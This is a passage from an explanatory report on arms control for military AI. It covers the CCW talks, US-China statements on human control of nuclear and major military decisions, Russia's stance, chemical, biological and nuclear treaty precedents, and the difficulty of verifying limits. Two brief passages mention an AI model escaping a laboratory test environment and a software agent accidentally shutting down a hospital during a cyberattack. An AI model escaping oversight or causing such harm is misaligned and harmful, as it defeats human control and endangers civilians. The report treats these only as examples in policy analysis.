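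According to RBC-Ukraine, The Guardian also reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye opposed new binding law. In the September statements, only Türkiye clearly did so, saying that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. France said then that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, and its November proposal included binding provisions. Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea praised consensus but avoided the question of binding law. They may have been more direct in private or changed their positions by November.

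The same article lists European countries, NATO members and China among those supporting or ready to support a new protocol. "European countries" is too broad, since Austria and Ireland wanted a treaty quickly while Britain did not commit itself. China's readiness to accept a protocol is plausible and consistent with its September statement, but China did not promise in that statement to accept a binding one.

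### The consensus rule and the major powers

The consensus rule clearly affected the result. In early September, statements by Brazil for 47 states and by Algeria for the CCW's African parties showed that a majority of the 128 parties wanted negotiations. Under majority voting, these states would probably have had a negotiating mandate by the end of November. The rule was also much of the reason Russia's procedural objections were effective, because a delegation that can withhold consent at the end of the week benefits from each day lost.

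Article 8 of the convention, to which Panama drew attention, offers a partial way around this. It lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol. A majority is 65 parties, and in August Stop Killer Robots had counted 66 that were ready to negotiate. But those parties may not be willing to call a conference over the objections of others, and the conference would have to adopt a protocol the same way states adopted the convention, by consensus.

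The rule alone cannot explain the lack of a treaty, because the CCW has produced binding law under it, including the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. In December 2002 the parties told a group to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells, without specifying its legal status, and they adopted a binding protocol within a year. Norway cites those talks as a model. The protocol deals mainly with clearing up after a war, and RBC-Ukraine's report that the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years is true only if the protocol is excluded for that reason.

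States that want stricter rules can also use the consensus requirement to block a weak agreement. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol on cluster munitions, and around 50 states rejected it because it was weaker than a treaty many of them had already joined outside the CCW.

The interests of the major powers therefore explain the lack of a treaty better than the voting rule does. Blinding lasers were not yet important to any army in 1995, and clearing unexploded shells did not require anyone to give up a weapon. By contrast, Russia is fighting a war with drones that carry targeting software, and the Pentagon has asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars for drones and autonomy. Changing the voting rule would probably produce a treaty, but it would bind only the states that accepted it, and Washington and Moscow could decline.

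Russia and the United States resist binding rules even though they could refuse to join a protocol. One likely reason is that a treaty can affect states that do not join it, by making a weapon harder to sell or by helping a rule develop into customary law. Governments that share some of their doubts have expressed similar concerns. India told the September meeting that states should avoid "stigmatization" of emerging technologies. Although the meeting's report is not binding, Türkiye insisted on recording that it did not accept the report's wording as settled customary law.

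## What have the three governments agreed with each other?

Outside the Geneva treaty talks, the United States and China have said that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Washington, they also agreed in November 2026 to keep people involved in other major military decisions, but nobody has published a text. Russia has joined neither understanding.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

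American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint text. According to China's account, as relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the two sides discussed technological risks and global governance, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The talks probably did not cover decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The two governments discussed a second round but do not appear to have held one before President Biden left office.

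Biden and Xi went further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said they had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the official Chinese summary echoed this. Even a one-sentence statement was unusual, because China had long resisted nuclear arms talks and Washington had been trying for months to overcome that resistance.

The sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. If a president ordered a launch because software had misidentified sunlight as missiles, a person would still have made the decision. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions, which would include early warning. The commitment Xi accepted is therefore narrower than the one the United States had already made with its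 allies.

The United States and China do not appear to have withdrawn the Lima statement, but they have done little to build on it. A year after the statement, the United States voted against the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command, and China abstained.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The Trump administration took up AI again when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The two countries also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

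The channel is the more practical of the two, but the fact sheet gave no starting date for it, as the Greek site InfoCom pointed out. The fact sheet also did not specify which incidents the channel covers or what each side must report. Those incidents might include a model escaping a laboratory's test environment or a naval drone straying into Chinese waters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the United States, created the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Neither man commands troops, and both mainly handle economic policy.

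A separate agreement may matter more to the armed forces. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, China's Foreign Ministry said the United States and China would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The ministry's statement gave few details and did not link the memorandum to AI. But if an autonomous ship fired by mistake, naval officers would probably need to talk to each other before economic officials did.

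Trump and Xi also described the purpose of their cooperation differently. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. China's account of the talks, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American technology to China.

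By 10 November Bessent expected the two sides to go further and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This doesn't necessarily conflict with Trump's refusal to share, because governments can compare test methods without handing over a model. Withholding the models would, however, limit how much either side could learn about the other's systems.

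### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had reached an understanding on military AI, and he worded it in three ways, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
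- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

China's account was more general. According to Rediff (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had urged Trump to cooperate in guarding against AI's security risks and in keeping the technology "under human control". Xinhua's report is compatible with all three of Bessent's versions, but it does not mention military decisions, and it describes a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement between the two men. Xi had also said much the same in September, so the report is weak evidence of a new Chinese commitment.

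Trump was vaguer than Bessent and spoke of a future agreement, whereas Bessent described one that already existed. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. On the day of Bessent's interview, Trump told reporters that "we're going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

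No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Most likely, the two presidents agreed on a general principle in conversation and Bessent supplied the military wording. They may instead have agreed on a more precise text in private, but Trump's remark about definitions makes this less likely.

### "Major" and "involved"

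Bessent's three versions would lead to different rules. The first covers "any military decisions", while the second and third cover only "major" ones, and the third may apply only to the moment of launch. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that the governments still have to define major actions and decide how much human participation is enough.

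A ship's defensive gun or missile system may fire at an incoming missile without anyone approving the shot. This is a military decision, so the first version would cover it, although the sailor who switched on the automatic mode might count as "involved". It doesn't look like a major action, because it lasts a few seconds and protects one ship. But if the target turned out to be a crewed Chinese fighter, the shot could start a war. A definition based on possible consequences might therefore include this system, even if one based on the size of an operation would leave it out.

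A swarm of 500 attack drones is easier to call major, at least if the governments judge the swarm as a whole rather than each drone. An officer's order to launch satisfies Bessent's third version, even if the drones then choose all their own targets. The first version could require a person to take part in each choice. If that person spent ten seconds on every target, 500 targets would take about 83 minutes. That would defeat much of the purpose of a swarm, so neither navy is likely to accept this stricter reading unintentionally.

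The hardest case is a cyberattack. Suppose an officer tells a software agent to find a way into a port's network, and two days later the agent shuts down the cranes and accidentally shuts down a nearby hospital too. The officer started the operation but did not choose the hospital as a target. It is also unclear whether breaking into the network was a military action, since intelligence agencies do the same to steal information. It may not be clear that the action was major until the damage is done. Bessent mentioned cyberattacks in the same interview, but as a reason for American laboratories to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models.

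"Involved" is also a much weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used in 2024. A person was involved when the Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado. Maven, as Palantir describes it, has people approve every target, which would satisfy all three of Bessent's versions. Under a loose reading of the understanding, the United States could have fought its whole air campaign against Iran as it did. The understanding would most clearly forbid software that starts a major attack without a human order, and neither government has said it wants such software.

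### What Russia has accepted

Russia's public nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. The doctrine makes no commitment to other countries on this point and does not address AI in early warning or in Perimeter, the Cold War retaliation system. Russia has also voted against the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command.

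Russia's closest exchanges on military AI have been with China. In February 2024, Russia's Foreign Ministry reported that Russian and Chinese officials had met in Beijing to discuss military uses of AI, and it described the two countries' approaches as close. In May 2024, Putin and Xi promised regular consultations on AI cooperation. Neither announcement contained a limit on weapons.

Russia and the United States appear to have no public understanding on military AI. In 2021 they set up a working group on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a title broad enough to include AI, but the United States suspended the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

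The meeting of all three presidents in Shenzhen, also on 19 November, did not fill that gap. The full text of their declaration, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, and does not mention AI. The White House released the declaration as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Rediff's *Xi Jinping greets Trump with rare airport hug in historic welcome* (2026) listed AI among the subjects for discussion, and the presidents may have talked about it. But Trump described it as a subject he had discussed with Xi, according to Mynet's *Dünyanın gözü Çin'deki Trump-Putin-Şi zirvesindeydi*.

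The fourth point could become relevant because the three countries promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, where any of them could raise the use of AI in early warning. In the third point, the only passage about enforcing law, they warn the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction, which amounts to asking for less outside scrutiny. At the wider summit that week, Putin offered to share Russia's AI expertise with the region, according to DNA India's *APEC Summit 2026* (2026), but the offer included no limits on AI.

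### What each understanding amounts to

| Understanding | Written | Public | Binding | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China talks, May 2024 | No agreed text | Separate accounts | No | No promise to check |
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | In each government's summary | Yes | No | No, because command systems are secret |
| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | In each government's summary | Yes, in outline | No | Only whether the two sides meet |
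| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | In each government's summary | Yes, but not its terms | No | Whether it works, but not whether the other side reports everything |
| US–China understanding in Shenzhen, November 2026 | No published text | Only through officials' remarks | No | No |
| Three-way declaration, November 2026 (nothing on AI) | Yes | Yes | No | Only whether the nuclear dialogue takes place |

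An unwritten understanding like the Shenzhen one can be legally binding if the parties intended to create a legal duty. In 1933 an international court held Norway to a spoken assurance that its foreign minister had given Denmark about Greenland. But nothing in the American or Chinese accounts suggests that Trump and Xi had that intention.

### First steps or cheap talk?

Supporters value such statements for the contacts they create. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last. Officials worried about a military exercise can now use the dialogue to ask about it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their Cold War hotline and agreements on military incidents without first settling their larger disputes.

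A promise not to do something can also be useful when neither side wants to do it. If American planners suspect that China might let software launch a nuclear weapon, they may prepare for it in ways that alarm Beijing, and a credible denial would help both countries. A credible promise would also help two cautious governments that would test their weapons fully if each trusted the other to do so.

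The denial is hard to make credible. In that example, each government is better off if its rival tests, so it would promise to test whether or not it intended to. The economist Robert Aumann made this argument about promises in similar games in 1990. A promise is therefore little evidence of what a government will do unless breaking it would be noticed or would harm that government.

Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismisses the three-way declaration's point on nuclear war as an old vow, because Reagan and Gorbachev had already agreed in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won. All five permanent members of the Security Council repeated the vow in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and soon began making nuclear threats. The vow was easy to repeat partly because it did not forbid the invasion or the threats.

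The US–China understandings differ in how much they require of each government. An incident channel requires each side to name someone who will answer, and the other side would notice if no one answered during an emergency. The Lima statement at least concerns one identifiable decision. The Shenzhen understanding is the weakest, because either government could claim to comply without changing any weapon or order. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war.

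The Pentagon's update of Directive 3000.09 would offer some evidence of whether the United States accepted any constraint at Shenzhen. If Hegseth added a requirement that a human approve actions defined as "major", Bessent's statement would become an order that American officers must follow. China could add the same requirement to PLA regulations, but outsiders would learn of it only if Beijing published them.

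## How did nuclear, chemical and biological weapons come under rules?

Binding treaties cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the United States, China and Russia have joined the main ones. These treaties are stricter than anything the three countries have accepted for military AI, but they differ greatly in strength. The chemical treaty bans the weapons for all members and provides for factory inspections, while the biological treaty has a ban but no inspections. The nuclear treaty lets five countries keep their weapons. The last agreement limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026.

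### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which promise to pursue disarmament. The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons but keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not confirm it.

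In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason. American protection and pressure also persuaded allies such as West Germany and South Korea not to acquire them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to make, so inspectors track them. A facility's operator reports how much material it had at the start of a period, what arrived, what left and what remains. Inspectors take their own measurements and investigate if too much is missing. Their benchmark is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which the IAEA can't rule out that a country could make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium,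 or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think 8 kg is too high, because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

This works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, but less well in a plant that dissolves spent fuel to recover plutonium, because every measurement of the liquid has some error. Suppose such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the standard error of its yearly balance is 1 percent, or 80 kg. If inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they would have a 95 percent chance of noticing a theft only if the missing amount were at least about 3.3 standard errors, or roughly 264 kg (33 significant quantities). Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and more frequent measurements.

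Accounting also can't find material that inspectors don't know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT party whose declared sites had passed inspection, had been secretly trying to enrich uranium. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them test surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. Countries can choose whether to accept it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

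The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, though all of them have volunteered some civilian sites. The IAEA's system therefore never gave anyone access to American, Chinese or Russian bombs. That system is a precedent for great powers inspecting other countries, which is much easier to arrange than inspecting each other.

### The failed review of 2026

NPT parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to the Iran conflict. The last draft contained a disputed line that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. The United States accused Iran of holding the conference hostage, and Iran replied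 that two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked it. An attempt to save some procedural reforms also failed because Russia, China and Iran opposed it.

The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) also blames the lack of new commitments on the five nuclear-weapon states' refusal to compromise. The first draft called for a successor to New START, the expired US–Russian treaty, and for maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. Both passages were gone by the fourth draft, which the United States said it was willing to accept.

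The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called the third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu of the UN said that the legal obligations remain. Both are right. The failure doesn't allow any more countries to build nuclear weapons, but it gives countries without them less reason to believe that the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty will keep their commitments. The next review is in 2031.

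### American and Russian limits

Washington and Moscow limited their long-range nuclear forces in a series of treaties from 1972. They checked compliance at first with satellites and later added inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads. The United States left that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

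New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, arms-control analysts Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote that no treaty, tacit arrangement or negotiation remained. Even if the deal existed, its six months would have run from February to August. A few Cold War agreements still apply, including one from 1971 on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, but none limits arsenals.

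According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Russia offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and says it received no answer. The Trump administration wants China in any new agreement. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and that Beijing insists they make large cuts first. Russia wants talks to take account of British and French weapons too. France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

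Each of these demands is defensible, but together they turn a negotiation between two countries into one among five whose forces are very unequal. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risk, but the text Xinhua published gives no date or format for it. Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism for the three countries.

### Chemical weapons

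The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries keep them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997, bans possession as well. It has 193 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are among the few countries outside it.

The CWC defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless a country has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and the type and quantity suit that purpose. It is therefore legal to keep ten tonnes of phosgene at a plastics factory but illegal to fill a shell with it. The definition also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. Negotiators added lists of chemicals, called schedules, so that inspectors would know where to look.

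| List | Example | Civilian use | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none | At most one tonne per country |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Declaration above 1 tonne a year at a plant, inspections above 10 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year at a plant, inspections above 200 |

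Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies report their production to their governments, which pass the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its inspectors visit plants to check that the equipment, records and chemicals match what was reported. Plants may shield trade secrets from inspectors, which the chemical industry lobbied for. Any party to the convention can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but none has. Governments may fear a retaliatory request or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

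Eight countries declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, most of them held by Russia and the United States. Both missed the final deadline of 2012 for destroying their stocks, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared weapons in July 2023. Still, no other treaty has eliminated declared stocks of a major weapon on this scale under international inspection.

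Undeclared weapons are the convention's weak point. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine after joining. When a joint investigation with the UN blamed Syria, Russia ended the investigation's mandate with a Security Council veto.

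Western governments accuse Russia of using Novichok nerve agents to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that such use had become widespread. Russia denies these accusations and makes similar ones against Ukraine. The OPCW has found CS, a tear gas, in samples from the Ukrainian front. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. The OPCW did not determine who had used the gas, and the more serious claims about chloropicrin rest mainly on intelligence from Ukraine's supporters. In 2025 the United States also accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denies.

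### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, it permits dangerous material for peaceful and protective purposes. But it has no inspectors, no list of declared factories and only a handful of permanent staff. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto.

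The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official sponsors with the United States and Britain, broke the ban almost at once. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that secretly developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and two years later a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

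The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. American intelligence agencies suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, but didn't learn how large its Biopreparat organisation was until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of Biopreparat's senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. An agreement among Russia, Britain and the United States to visit each other's sites collapsed in the 1990s, largely over access to military laboratories. The US government still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which the Russian government denies.

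Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a verification system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American defence and business secrets. A working group took up the subject again after 2022, but the convention still has no inspectors. Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would lead work on an AI system to verify the ban. Software might help to spot suspicious purchases or publications, but it couldn't identify what is stored in freezers that inspectors can't access.

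### Licences for civilian work

Treaties bind governments, which have to control companies and laboratories through national law. In the United States nobody may run a commercial power reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which reviews the reactor's design, site, safety systems and security. China and Russia have their own nuclear regulators. Chemical plants usually need environmental and safety permits, and the CWC requires every party to write the treaty's bans into its criminal law. These controls can also lapse, as one did in July 2023, when Congress did not renew an American programme that protected high-risk chemical plants against terrorists.

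American laboratories must register with the government to keep anthrax bacteria or any of several dozen other dangerous agents and toxins, and staff with access must pass an FBI security check. An international agreement authorises only two collections of the smallpox virus, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia.

Civilian regulators sometimes have power over the armed forces too. In July 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, America's public-health agency, halted work on dangerous pathogens at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, partly because of problems with decontaminating wastewater. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license nuclear weapons or the Navy's reactors. Civilian AI law likewise does not cover military systems, so no civilian agency could have halted Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, after the strike on the school in Minab.

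### Why states accepted limits

States give up a weapon most easily when they doubt its military value. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, roughly 1 percent of the military dead, and masks and changes in the wind made it unreliable. President Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons were slow and hard to control, and that a country with nuclear weapons hardly needed them. But governments can judge the same weapon differently. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme, and Iraq found gas very useful in the 1980s against poorly protected Iranian troops.

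Nobody doubted the value of nuclear weapons, but shared danger led the United States and the Soviet Union to accept limits on them. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, leaders of both countries had reason to fear a war that neither wanted, and both had an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. They sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together and pressed their allies to join. That pressure and joint sponsorship are a large part of why the treaty has 191 parties even though it treats countries so unequally.

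Public revulsion, especially against poison and disease, helped bring these weapons under rules. It gives governments a reason to join a ban and makes violations politically damaging, which may be why Syria and Russia deny using gas instead of defending it. But revulsion alone doesn't stop a determined army. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s even though it had joined the Geneva Protocol.

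Finally, states need a way to detect cheating, unless they don't much care whether the other side cheats, as the United States at first didn't with biological weapons. For weapons that could decide a war, they usually want inspections or good satellite images, which are much easier to get for some technologies than for others.

### Telling weapons from civilian technology

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that two features of a technology determine how much this hinders arms control. One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian versions. If they look alike, a treaty needs more intrusive inspections. The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If its use is widespread, inspectors who come to check one weapon may also learn about many others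 and about commercial secrets.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits with satellites, later inspections | Nuclear and chemical technology: treaties with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: limits with little or no inspection | Drones since 2006 and cyber weapons: no agreements. Biotechnology since 1953: a ban without verification |

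Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, yet they also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that Germany was not building a bomb. Chemical technology is a mixed case. Industry uses it everywhere, but armies gave it to specialised units, so an inspector at a dye factory might learn trade secrets but not war plans.

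The military and civilian versions of a technology can also become easier to tell apart, which makes limits easier to agree on. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. Washington demanded inspections, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch pads, so the two countries could agree on limits without inspectors.

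In the late 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to ban anti-satellite weapons. One difficulty was that a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration later concluded that inspections might help but would reveal too much about other American systems.

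Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 29 episodes covering 24 technologies and found strong support in 23. They did the coding themselves and already knew which treaties had succeeded, which weakens this evidence. Only five episodes fall in the worst category, which they call the "dead zone". One of these is motor vehicles, and verification was probably not the main reason they were never banned.

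They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, and to pose "insurmountable challenges" for control. Military and civilian AI may differ only in their code, and a government that showed its code to inspectors might reveal the weaknesses of every system that uses it. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) reaches the same conclusion and considers an NPT-like ban on lethal AI drones unwise as well as unlikely. Ferguson invests in AI companies, but the espionage problem he describes is real.

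There are two reasons to treat this forecast with some caution. First, Vaynman and Volpe left out of their data any technology that only supports or improves other weapons, such as communications. This would exclude most military AI, including Maven, so their data has no comparable cases. Second, some narrower categories of AI may be easier to control than AI as a whole. Lasers, for example, have hundreds of military and industrial uses, but the 1995 ban covers only blinding lasers and has no inspections.

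### How military AI compares

The conditions that helped earlier treaties apply unevenly to the three main military uses of AI.

| Condition | Autonomous weapons | Decision-support systems | AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful military value | No, at least for drones under jamming | No | Yes for launching without a person; less so for early warning |
| Shared danger | Some, mainly from accidental clashes | Little, except in a crisis between nuclear powers | Very high |
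| Great-power sponsors | None | None | Partial: the United States and China accept human control of nuclear use |
| Public revulsion | Considerable | Mostly after mistaken strikes | Probably strong |
| Detectable activity | The drone, but not always its software setting | Hardly any | Hardly any |

Many people find autonomous weapons repugnant, as they do chemical weapons, because they object to a machine choosing whom to kill. In an Ipsos poll around the end of 2020, 61 percent of respondents in 28 countries opposed such weapons, though Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against them, commissioned the poll. But armies had already learned the limits of gas when they banned it, and they are still discovering what autonomous drones can do. Ferguson claims that drones now cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. People still steer many of those drones, so the figure doesn't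 measure autonomy, but it explains why no army at war would give up software that gets a drone through jamming.

The CWC's way of defining weapons could work for military AI. A rule against drones that hunt people by themselves could cover models that don't exist yet, and a list of known types could tell governments where to start. But inspectors couldn't use quantity as evidence, as chemical inspectors can when they find a factory with 50 tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient and no customers. A targeting program takes up the same space on a military server as on a civilian one, and making a thousand copies costs almost nothing.

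Decision-support systems fit the older model worst. They are useful, they endanger mainly the enemy's civilians, and no great power has proposed limits on them. They also run on ordinary computers and share much of their software with business tools, so inspectors checking one program could learn a lot about a country's intelligence sources. The closest precedent, if any applies, is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Vaynman and Volpe recommend this approach for technologies in the dead zone, but acknowledge that other countries can respond only after the damage is done. At Minab, even a partial account of the targeting took months to emerge.

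Some differences between nuclear weapons and AI affect all three uses. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, note that governments built the first nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons also need large plants and rare materials, and they changed slowly enough for negotiators to keep up. The IAEA could choose 8 kg of plutonium as its benchmark because physics determines roughly how much a bomb needs. AI has no such natural threshold, and a fixed amount of computing power would be a poor substitute because engineers keep finding ways to do the same task with less.

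Nuclear command is the most promising area for a limit on AI, although it is also among the hardest to inspect. Leaders have little to gain from letting software launch missiles, and a false alarm could be catastrophic. They were already keeping this decision for themselves long before AI became a concern, so a ban on launching without a person would mostly rule out something they don't want to do. They have more reason to want AI that sorts early-warning data, because it could give a president more time or better information, and no government has offered to do without it.

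The BWC is a warning even for the easier ban. American officials accepted it without inspections partly because they thought germ weapons were of little use, and they wrongly assumed that Moscow agreed. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, its partly automated retaliation system, without telling the United States, even though a secret system can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it. Yarynich, the Soviet officer who later described Perimeter, said it was partly meant to reassure Soviet leaders that they could wait before responding to an alarm.

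## Could limits on military AI be verified?

Inspectors could verify some limits. They could count large armed drones and might be able to detect the training of a large AI model. But they have no practical way to confirm in advance that a drone can't attack without a person's approval.

A single software setting may determine whether a small attack drone waits for an operator to approve each target or attacks whatever its software selects. Gubrud and Altmann wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that making such a weapon fully autonomous could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Both belong to a group of scientists that campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, so they had no reason to exaggerate the difficulty of verifying one.

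### What each kind of check could find

| Check | What it could reveal | What it would miss | Effect of a software update |
|---|---|---|---|
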